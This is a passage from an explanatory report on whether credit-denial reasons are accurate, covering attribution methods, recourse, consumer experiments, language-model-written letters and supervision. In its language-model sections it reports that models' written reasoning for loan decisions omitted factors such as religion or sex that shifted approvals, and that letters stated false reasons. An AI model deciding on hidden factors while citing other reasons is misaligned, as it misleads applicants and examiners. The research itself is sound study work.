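| FICO home-equity loans, logistic regression | 41% | 37% | 22% | 77% | 93% |
| FICO home-equity loans, boosted trees | 25% | 22% | 53% | 82% | 93% |
| German loans, logistic regression | 74% | 18% | 7% | 100% | 92% |
| German loans, boosted trees | 68% | 20% | 12% | 99% | 100% |
| Kaggle credit data, logistic regression | 72% | 12% | 16% | 47% | 66% |
| Kaggle credit data, boosted trees | 76% | 12% | 12% | 43% | 42% |

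The poor results in the last two columns are partly due to the models, not the explanations. With boosted trees on the FICO data, three-quarters of denied applicants had no single change that would have worked, so no list could have included one. For about 70% of the remaining quarter, the SHAP list included an input that would have worked if changed. The equivalent figure for the Kaggle data is 75%.

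On the German data, only about 1% of the SHAP lists for the boosted trees include an input the applicant could change to get approved, probably because a person can change just 9 of the 36 inputs. Removing the unchangeable inputs before ranking raised that share to 33%.

The measure also doesn't count changes that work only in combination. It would treat the toy notice with the delinquency and the inquiries as a complete failure, although an applicant who fixed both would get the loan.

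Even when changing an input can lead to approval, naming it may mislead an applicant if the notice doesn't say how far to change it, or in which direction. In a further test with boosted trees on the Kaggle data, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of her available credit whom the model would approve at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. A model can evidently end up rewarding lower income, though Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a lender would ever use such a model. A lender can prevent this by requiring the estimated risk never to rise with income.

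### People with no route to approval

Any list that looks like advice misleads applicants who have no route to approval. A lender can look for such applicants before it uses a model. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) samples records that a person could reach and tests whether the share of approvals among them falls below a small threshold, such as 1%. If 300 randomly chosen records all lead to denial, a lender can be about 95% confident that the true share of approvals is below 1%.

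Checking each person in a dataset cannot establish whether future applicants will be able to change the model's decision. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) therefore checks whole regions of possible applicants at once, and reports that person-by-person checks miss some of the people who cannot change their outcome.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing only responsive inputs, meaning those where a single change could lead to approval. In their tests, this left about two inputs per applicant. Applicants who need to make several changes together would get a warning saying so. If no changes would work, the applicant would get no explanation, and the developers or regulators would get an alert instead.

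This could not lawfully replace the American notice, because every denied applicant is entitled to the principal reasons, including those she can't change. Barocas and colleagues distinguish principal reasons, which justify a decision, from counterfactuals, which guide future action. The same list can't be relied on to do both, as tests by Blattner and colleagues also suggest.

A lender should give the reasons first and then, under a separate heading, either describe at least one tested route to approval or say that it found none. The applicant in the toy example could then learn that her delinquency and inquiries contributed most to the denial, and that lower utilisation would have been enough for approval.

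### What consumers do with an explanation

All of this assumes that people can use what they read. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a randomised experiment that tested this with 8,860 British adults. Participants imagined themselves as the applicant in five invented cases, decided whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision, and earned money for correct answers.

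Two of the decisions were correct, and three were wrongful rejections. In one rejection, the algorithm used incorrect data, a debt collection account the applicant never had. In another, it relied entirely on one input. In the third, it left out relevant inputs, including an income of £280,000. The researchers judged whether each decision was correct by their own predictions of who would miss a payment.

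Each participant saw one of four explanations. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, used or not, alongside the averages for past applicants. Another listed only the inputs the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. A third combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of correct judgements and the share of participants who felt confident about challenging a wrong decision.

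| | All data | Inputs used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant inputs ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Listing the inputs used, which is closest to an American notice, made people slightly better at spotting incorrect data but worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was poor. Adding the exact rule made them worse still. Yet participants who saw how the algorithm worked felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suspect that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. If so, a perfectly faithful explanation can make a bad decision harder to challenge.

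Real applicants would probably find data errors harder to spot than participants in the experiment did. Participants saw the applicant's true details next to the data the algorithm had used, whereas an American notice can list "utilisation" as a reason without giving the recorded figure. The study had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none, and participants were not asked what the applicant should change.

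Studies of counterfactuals have mixed results. According to a summary in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important inputs, especially after an unfavourable decision, but a counterfactual that does not suit the person's needs may be worse than a list. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants made loan decisions as lenders. Those who saw counterfactuals understood the explanations less well than those who saw lists of inputs.

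Applicants who find advice actionable may still not get a loan. Barocas and colleagues suggest studying the records of people who eventually succeeded to see which changes worked for applicants in similar circumstances. Credit bureaus probably already have much of the necessary data because they follow the same borrowers for years.

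## Can a language model supply the reasons?

Lenders could use a language model to turn a list of four factors into a letter that most applicants could follow. How far anyone can trust the letter depends on where its reasons come from. The language model might reword an attribution that other software has computed, guess why a credit model it has no access to made a decision, or explain a credit judgement it made itself.

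### Rewording a computed attribution

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested both rewording and guessing. Using 39,239 loans that LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011, they trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model to predict default from 24 inputs. For 500 borrowers kept out of the training data, they ranked the inputs by their contribution to the prediction, using SHAP for the trees and coefficient times value for the regression. They then gave the cases to the language models GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

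In the rewording test, each language model received the finished ranking and had to return the names in the same order. The 3,000 outputs contained one mistake, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months.

The language models did little more than copy in this test. They were told not to reorder or explain anything, and the prompt did not include the borrower's data. A real letter has to include the borrower's figures and whether each one helped or hurt, which gives the language model more chances to make a mistake.

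Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested full letters. They used public data on German loan applicants from the 1970s, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students. For each dataset, they trained a random forest without protected attributes such as sex, age and race, then picked 100 people who got an unfavourable result. Five language models were asked to explain each decision in up to 250 words, using the person's data, averages for the people the random forest accepted, and the three inputs with the largest Shapley values.

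Another language model then extracted the claims in each letter so the researchers could compare them with the attribution. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The table shows how often the letters to German loan applicants gave the right figures, the right direction (whether a factor counted for or against the applicant) and the right order of importance.

| Language model | Figures | Direction | Order |
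|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Mistral Large | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 61% | 74% |
| Ministral 14B | 92% | 68% | 70% |

Across all four datasets, in 86% of the errors in direction, the explanation presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, for instance, having no checking account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" lowered the estimated risk, although each sounds like a bad sign. GPT-4o-mini never described any of the three correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

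A language model can therefore have the correct attribution in its prompt and still write what people would expect to read. Each of these errors would be a false reason for denial on an American notice. A lender can catch many of them by comparing every letter with the attribution before sending it, much as the researchers did.

### Which applicants get the worse letters

Van den Bulck and colleagues also compared the letters that different social groups received. To find the cause of any difference, they had the language models write each letter with the protected attributes shown, hidden, or changed. They found 59 statistically significant differences, of which 19 were in accuracy, 34 in what the letters mentioned, and 6 in tone.

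Most of the differences in accuracy between groups came from mistakes that the language models made for everyone. In the German data, GPT-4o-mini tended to put the checking account first whatever its rank. The checking account was the leading factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the letters named the right leading factor for 90% of men and 65% of women. Hiding the protected attributes does not solve this problem. With them hidden, GPT-4o-mini ranked the factors correctly 86% of the time for applicants under 30 and 64% of the time for older ones. The two most accurate language models showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups.

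Differences in content came mainly from the protected attributes themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white applicants, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% fell to 10%. The assurance was true, but it took up part of the 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 28% when race was hidden.

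GPT-4o-mini made a worse mistake with the Portuguese students. It mentioned health in 28% of its letters to students in poor health. Nearly half of all its mentions of health included the claim that health affected the result, even though the prompt had stated that the model did not use health.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences between groups when the protected attributes were hidden, but the study had only 100 people per dataset and could have missed small differences. A lender still has good reason to keep these attributes out of the prompt, because a letter explaining a model's decision does not need them if the model never used them.

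Even a letter that is perfectly faithful to the attribution repeats every fault in it. If the attribution leaves the toy applicant's utilisation out of her top two factors, the letter will leave it out too, however clearly it is written.

A letter can also add claims that the attribution does not support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told one German applicant, who had asked for a 48-month loan, that requesting a much shorter one would help most. The letter scored 100% for figures, direction and order, but the language model could not check this advice by running the altered application through the random forest. The researchers' prompt had asked for advice. A lender could instead supply a counterfactual it has already tested, or ask for no advice.

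### Guessing the reasons of another model

In their guessing test, Geng and colleagues gave each language model the borrower's 24 values and the predicted probability of default, but not the ranking, and asked it to name the four inputs that contributed most. In one version they also gave it two examples with the correct answers, taken from the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk. The table shows the average share of the four leading inputs that each language model identified.

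| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random choice | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Someone who picked four of the 24 inputs at random would get 4 × 4/24 = 0.67 inputs right on average, a score of 0.17. Without examples, three of the six scores are below that. A language model can score below chance if it keeps naming the same few inputs while the credit model's ranking keeps putting others first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed all four inputs in 76% of cases on the regression, compared with 46% for random picks.

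This is probably partly because the researchers measured each input's contribution to the regression as its coefficient times its value. That measure in effect compares the borrower with an imaginary person who has zero on every input, including credit score. Suppose each point of credit score lowers the log-odds by 0.005. A score of 700 then contributes −3.5, which puts it near the top of the ranking. Compared with a typical borrower who scores 715, it contributes only +0.075. The researchers' measure also assigns no contribution to an input that equals zero, such as the number of recent delinquencies for most borrowers.

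In the only regression ranking the paper prints in full, the borrower's highest and lowest credit scores come first and second. The debt-to-income ratio is 11th, utilisation 16th and the interest rate 17th. The two credit scores are nearly the same input, since they differ by exactly four points in every borrower record the paper prints. A language model that sensibly named only one would lose a point.

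The low scores on the regression therefore partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as a reason. The boosted trees are a fairer test because SHAP compares borrowers with reference data. Without examples, the best score on the trees was 0.23.

Examples helped, perhaps by revealing which inputs the yardstick usually ranks highest. When the same few inputs rank highest for most borrowers, a language model can copy their names from the examples without working out anything about the individual borrower. Using the same list for every borrower might work as well. Even with examples, the best result was all four inputs correct for 13 of the 500 borrowers. The credit model predicted that half of the 500 would repay, so the test was only partly about reasons for denial.

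Geng and colleagues also asked for a ranking of all 24 inputs. Without examples, GPT-4-turbo's top 20 for the regression contained 83% of the true top 20, the same as random choice would give. Its top five contained 39% of the true top five, compared with 21% expected by chance. It had barely beaten chance when asked for only four reasons, so its choice of leading reasons seems to depend on how many the prompt requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash never returned a complete list.

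### What a stronger language model could fix

All three language models in that test are now old. Newer ones would probably do better at some parts of it, such as returning complete lists, detecting duplicate inputs, and drawing on general knowledge of what predicts default. If a credit model relies on the usual predictors, an informed guess will often be right.

But no improvement in the writer can make up for missing information. Suppose a second lender uses this model:

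log-odds = −8 + 4 (if a delinquency and many inquiries occur together) + 3 (if the history is short) + 2.5 (if utilisation is high)

The toy applicant has log-odds of 1.5 and a default probability of 82% under both lenders' models. Her two largest Shapley values, measured against a spotless reference, are for the delinquency and the inquiries under the original model, but for the short history and utilisation under the second lender's. A language model that sees only her file and the 82% gets the same prompt in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different answers, and any pair it names will be wrong for at least one lender.

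*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested how well 20 language models explained refusals made under written rules, such as those for public housing. It measured how often changing the facts cited in an explanation could have reversed the refusal. When the rules were in the prompt and a case had several possible reasons, the newest commercial models cited facts that could have reversed the refusal 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for open models of 8 to 21 billion parameters. Stronger models were better at using the rules in the prompt. But when the researcher removed the rules, the strongest open model's score fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% for public housing.

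A lender could instead let a language model run the credit model on altered applicant files, or read the credit model's code. Current language models can do this, and the explanation would no longer be a guess. But the language model would then be doing what existing explanation methods do, and the lender would face the same choices as with those methods.

### Explaining its own credit judgement

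A language model that itself assesses the applicant might seem better able to explain the result. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for scoring, so the evidence comes from experiments.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four small open models to estimate the probability that each borrower would repay, and to classify each input's effect as positive, negative or neutral. It compared these classifications with Shapley values computed from the same models' estimates. For the 12 numerical inputs in the loan data, the classifications agreed with the Shapley values between 25% and 67% of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33% agreement.

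The question was about each input in general, not a particular applicant. A language model may have answered from common knowledge about lending rather than explaining its own estimates. That would still be a problem for a lender that used such answers as reasons.

A related paper, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), found better agreement. It looked closely at two inputs in LendingClub data, again with small models, and the stated effects mostly matched the Shapley values. Gemma 2 was the exception. Gemma 2's explanation was that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but high ratios seemed to raise its estimates of repayment. None of the three language models predicted repayment as well as boosted trees did.

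Neither paper depends on what a language model wrote about an individual decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this written reasoning more directly, using seven larger models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The researchers made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and asked the language model to reason in writing and then approve or reject each version. They flagged a factor if it shifted the approval rate by a statistically significant amount but the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

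All seven models had at least one such hidden factor in their loan decisions. Five approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men. Three favoured applications that suggested good English, and two favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

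The researchers collected only one response to each version, so some reversals may be random, but chance would not consistently favour one group across thousands of applications. A stated reason can therefore be true of the file without explaining the decision, since the same debt-to-income ratio appeared with both outcomes.

Reasoning that mentions more factors is not necessarily more faithful. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan cases it tended to call them irrelevant. The method counts such a dismissal as a mention, so it may have missed some factors that Grok dismissed but that still affected its decisions.

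The most favourable evidence comes from outside credit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answer to a similar case. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models made the predictions, with and without the explanation. The measure was

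gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.25, because they remove a quarter of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's explanation of its own answer also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Language models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors.

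These results are compatible with the hidden factors in the loan test. A factor that changes a few decisions in a hundred hardly affects how predictable a model is on average, but it may be the main reason for those denials. A gain in average predictability is therefore not enough for a lender that owes every denied applicant accurate reasons.

A lender that used a language model to score applicants could compute attributions for it as for any other black box. With 21 inputs, AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 runs of the model per applicant to get only a rough estimate of the Shapley values, based on four random orders of the inputs.

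## Who can tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones?

A rejected applicant can compare the reasons on a notice with her credit file, but she can't run the lender's model to check whether those reasons drove the decision. The lender can run it, and also chooses the explanation method, the reference profile and the grouping of inputs. These choices matter because different reasonable ones can produce different reasons.

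### How often explanation methods conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

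The interviewees looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They mostly ignored the size of the attributions, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. Krishna and colleagues based their measures of agreement on what the interviewees compared. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that appear in the same position in both.

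The results depend heavily on k, the number of top factors compared. In the toy model, changing LIME's bandwidth can swap the top two of the four factors with the bottom two. Feature agreement between the two explanations is then 0 at k = 2 but 1 at k = 4, because both lists now include every factor. Rank agreement is 0 in both cases.

Krishna and colleagues trained four kinds of model on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs, then used several explanation methods on the predictions for 200 of them. They gave each method enough samples for its results to settle, so random variation explains little of the disagreement between methods. The methods disagreed more on the loan data than on data about reoffending, which had only seven inputs, and at least as much on a neural network as on a logistic regression. The researchers suggest that complicated models are harder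 to approximate, so different methods get them wrong in different ways.

That may be part of the cause, but some of these methods report a model's slope and others multiply the slope by the applicant's value, so their results would differ even if both were correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a conflict is informative only if both methods explain the same output, use the same reference and treat missing inputs the same way. The German models were also poor. They were right 69% to 75% of the time, when calling every borrower a good risk would have been right about 70% of the time, so they had learned little that an explanation could reveal.

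Later studies of credit data have found that SHAP and LIME agree more on which inputs matter than on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the input LIME ranked first, owning a home outright, ranked 11th under SHAP. On the German data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six of its top ten with several versions of SHAP, which all had the same top ten. Agreement on the top ten offers little reassurance to a lender that has room for only four reasons.

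*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between explanation methods as useful information. In its credit case study, three methods agreed about the effects of loan duration, loan amount and having no checking account, but not about age. TreeSHAP and LIME gave several older groups negative contributions, while KernelSHAP gave them contributions close to zero. The paper recommends presenting such results as uncertain. An analyst can report that uncertainty, but a denial notice either lists a factor or leaves it out.

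### How data scientists choose between them

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The examples came from a model that predicts reoffending, not from a credit model. Participants chose KernelSHAP two-thirds of the time. In about a third of cases, they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition.

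An analyst who chooses between explanations by intuition will favor plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model. If the model has learned something odd, the analyst will discard the explanation that reveals it.

Fourteen participants had faced such conflicts at work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, five had no way of deciding, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's finding that 86% had no principled method therefore describes 12 people, but the interviews give no evidence that better practice was common.

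*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Analysts would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can still both miss a principal reason.

### When the lender would rather not be challenged

A developer debugging a model wants the explanation that reveals the most, but a lender writing to a rejected applicant may prefer the one that is hardest to dispute. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues call debugging a cooperative context and a loan denial an adversarial one, and argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial contexts.

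People want explanations so they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation is no use for any of these. Explanations can build trust between people because someone who keeps giving false ones gets found out. But a loan applicant may deal with the lender only once, and so may never learn that the explanation was false.

They also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. Every explanation method relies on assumptions about what to measure, and more than one set is reasonable. The lender can therefore influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, reference data and even the model itself. An outsider can't refute the explanation, because there is no correct one to compare it with.

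A lender can have a very wide choice of true statements. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German data. When they used a boosted-tree model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person, fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. A lender that switched between the two models would therefore have a largely different set of true statements to choose from.

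The toy lender could use this freedom without saying anything false. If it suspected its records of credit limits were unreliable, it could choose the spotless reference, and a notice limited to two reasons would then not mention utilisation.

Deliberate deception is possible too. Researchers have shown that explanations can hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic.

A loan decision can have several true explanations, depending on whom the lender compared the applicant with and how it divided joint effects, so Bordt and colleagues go too far when they say that there is no true reason to find. Once the lender has stated both choices, anyone with access to the model can calculate whether the list of reasons is right. The applicant can't check the list herself because she has no access to the model and usually doesn't know what the comparison was.

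Lenders and applicants also share some interests. A lender that rejects a good borrower because of a data error loses a customer, and giving false reasons can get it sued. But a lender gains little by naming the factor most likely to start a dispute, so selective explanations remain a concern.

### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could prescribe the method, the reference profile and the grouping of inputs, so that lenders could not pick convenient reasons case by case. Bordt and colleagues point out that there is no objective basis for preferring one plausible method over another. A regulator could still choose one, because a shared convention is useful even if another would have worked equally well.

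Fair lending offers a precedent. Lenders that want to test for racial discrimination often don't know their customers' race, and the CFPB published a way to estimate it from surnames and addresses. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, and many described this method as standard. One said it was "not perfect, but we can all coalesce around" it.

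However, a prescribed method would give every lender the same blind spots. If the rule required Shapley values and a spotless reference, no lender with the toy model would tell the applicant about her utilisation. Lenders would also still choose their own models, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could call a model's settings improper if the model predicted well on the lender's data.

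### Checking the notice against the model

An examiner who can run the lender's model can test its explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access no longer needs the explanations and should test the decisions directly. To look for discrimination, for example, she could run the model on a dataset she chose and compare the results for different groups.

This argument is convincing for discrimination, since a lender has no interest in choosing explanations that reveal it, but less so for denial notices. Applicants are entitled to accurate reasons, so an examiner has to check the stated reasons for accuracy rather than ignore them.

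For the toy applicant, an examiner could recalculate the Shapley values to confirm that the notice follows the lender's stated method. She could then change the factors that the notice leaves out. The effect of changing utilisation would show that the method omits something important, though it would not prove the notice false. With the source code, she could also confirm that the lender used the method it described.

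### What should a regulator ask to see?

Nobody can read a model with 500 inputs, so an examiner has to ask for some kind of summary. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study which summary is best and when a regulator should insist on a simple model instead. (Blattner also co-wrote the FinRegLab tests.)

One approach treats the problem as a game between a regulator and a lender. The regulator picks a few inputs and specifies the coefficients that a linear regression of the model's predictions on those inputs must have. The lender then builds the most accurate model that meets this condition. The lender follows the regulator's preferences on everything the regression summarizes and its own preferences on the rest. The alternative is to require a model simple enough for the regulator to control completely, which loses useful information.

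If the two sides disagree about what the model should predict, the regulator does better with a complex model and a summary whenever

disagreement that the summary misses < information that the simple model loses

Both sides of this inequality are mean squared errors. The left side measures the part of the gap between the lender's and the regulator's ideal models that a regression on the chosen inputs can't capture. The right side measures the part of the regulator's ideal model that the best simple model can't capture.

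A small example shows how this works. In one of the paper's illustrations, a home-equity credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a downturn, and the regulator cares only about downturns. Suppose the two sides want these effects on the predicted chance of repayment, in percentage points:

| Fact about the borrower | Lender's ideal model | Regulator's ideal model |
|---|---|---|
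| Past default | −20 | −20 |
| Many inquiries | −10 | −10 |
| Home-equity credit line | +4 | −4 |

If each fact is true of half the borrowers, independently of the others, getting an effect wrong by e points adds e²/4 to the mean squared error. A simple model that uses only past defaults leaves out the other two effects, so its error from the regulator's point of view is 10²/4 + 4²/4 = 29. If the lender uses a complex model and the regulator checks the effect of past defaults, the 8-point disagreement about credit lines remains, and the error is 8²/4 = 16. If the regulator checks the effect of credit lines instead, the error is 0.

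A general-purpose explanation tool would pick past defaults, because they account for most of the variation in the predictions. But the two sides already agree about past defaults, and Blattner, Nelson and Spiess conclude that a summary should target the source of the disagreement. A simple model can still do better than a complex one if the complex model's summary is badly chosen. If many inquiries lowered the prediction by only 4 points, the simple model's error would be 8, half that of the complex model with the wrong summary.

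The researchers tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 inputs, and the simple models and the summaries used five inputs. The regulator wanted a smaller gap between minority borrowers and others, and the lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

| Model | Gap in approval rates, in percentage points | Mean squared error of predictions |
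|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

Both restricted complex models were more accurate than either simple model and had smaller gaps. In a second test, where the regulator worried about a downturn, the targeted summary was barely better than the general one, with downturn errors of 0.1555 and 0.1564. The lender's gain was also less clear. Using the paper's weights for good and bad times, the lender's average error was about 0.13 under the restricted complex models but 0.12 under a simple model of its own choosing.

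This approach answers part of the conflict-of-interest argument, because the regulator decides what to ask before the lender chooses a model. But the lender in the game wants only accurate predictions and has no wish to mislead anyone. The summary also describes the model's behaviour across all borrowers, so it can't show whether one borrower's notice is right.

Targeted checks could still help with notices. Lenders and applicants are most likely to disagree about factors that are easy to dispute or awkward to name. An examiner could sample denials and check whether such factors affect the model's output more than the factors listed on the notices.

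### Judging lenders by results

Regulators could also ignore explanations and penalise bad outcomes, such as excessive defaults. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess see a role for this but warn that outcomes arrive late and that a regulator can't easily tell a bad choice from bad luck. Lenders who fear punishment for bad luck may become too cautious. The researchers therefore expect the best policy to combine penalties with checks on the model before the lender uses it.

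The only way to tell whether a lender's notices give accurate reasons is to check the reasons themselves. Two lenders could approve exactly the same people and see the same defaults, while one sent accurate reasons and the other sent false ones.

### What banks and examiners check now

The interviews by Black and colleagues show what supervision can achieve, although they concern discrimination rather than the accuracy of notices. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. Banks typically rate each model's risk, review its inputs for possible stand-ins for a protected characteristic, and, for the riskiest models, compare results across groups. If they find a disparity, many search for a less discriminatory model, usually by removing one input at a time and retraining.

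Interviewees said that regular examinations motivated the search for alternatives more than the threat of lawsuits did. A bank lawyer said the search was "really probably more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". If the same is true of notices, regular examinations will do more to prevent false reasons than giving applicants the right to sue over them.

But banks also learn what examiners accept. Some tested only for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, and one often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data. Much of the work was writing documents to justify a model to regulators. If examiners accepted feature-attribution charts as proof that the stated reasons were accurate, banks would probably submit many of them.

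The supervisors' own guidance is not much more demanding. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed model risk guidelines from five countries and found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. Most of the guidelines do require people independent of the developers to validate a model. The 2026 American guidance sets no standard for faithfulness either.

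Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that explanations can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, and that there is no accepted test of whether they are correct. They suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for complex models. Unless the bank reported all the results and said what question each method answers, this would only give it more explanations to choose from.

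They would also let banks use some models that fall short of explainability standards, if the models perform much better than simpler ones and the gap in explainability is limited. In return, banks would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to stop using the model quickly. These safeguards protect the bank if the model fails, but they do little for an applicant whose notice gives the wrong reasons, because a stable and profitable model can still come with false explanations.

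Access to the model is also a practical obstacle. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half of firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. A supplier may refuse to reveal how its model works, so the bank can't always give an examiner the information they need. Supervisors also need staff who can judge the explanations they receive, which the paper calls "no trivial task".

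Even good supervision can disappear quickly. Before the CFPB changed its discrimination rules in 2026, it had already said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues say this essentially ended its reviews of unequal outcomes. Examinations are also confidential, so a rejected applicant normally can't find out whether anyone has checked her lender's explanations, or what they found.

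## Would an interpretable model lend as well?

An examiner can check a lender's stated reasons more easily if the model is interpretable, because she can compare them with the model itself. Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and lenders would lose little by using them if they predicted default as well as black boxes do. But a lender with an interpretable model still has to decide which reasons to put on the notice.

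### How interpretable models work

The scorecard is the oldest type of interpretable credit model, and *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports that it still dominates much of regulated lending. Developers can improve a scorecard by constraining it so that the estimated risk never falls when, for example, the number of late payments rises.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, show how to do this for an outside risk score on which higher numbers are safer. (Rudin was part of the team.) Their model checks whether the score is below 64, 71, 76 and 81, and adds 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points of risk respectively for each yes. Anyone with a recorded score also gets −1.094. The points add up as follows:

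| Outside risk score | Points towards risk |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64–70 | 1.017 |
| 71–75 | 0.269 |
| 76–80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The training procedure cannot give any of the four checks a negative number, so the points can only rise as the score falls.

A generalised additive model gives each input a curve instead of a few bands:

log-odds = constant + curve for input 1 + curve for input 2 + …

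The curves can be smooth functions called splines, sums of small boosted trees that each use one input, or small neural networks. Anyone can plot a curve and read off what a given value adds. Many versions also include pairwise terms, which are two-way tables for inputs that affect each other.

The table shows two predictions from an invented model of this kind. Both applicants have utilisation of 85% and three inquiries, but one has a two-year credit file and the other a fifteen-year file.

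| Reading | Two-year file | Fifteen-year file |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Length of history | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Utilisation | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Inquiries | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| History and utilisation together | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Log-odds | −1.5 | −3.3 |
| Default probability | 18% | 3.6% |

With a 10% cutoff, the lender denies the first applicant and approves the second. The pairwise term gives the same utilisation more weight when the credit file is short.

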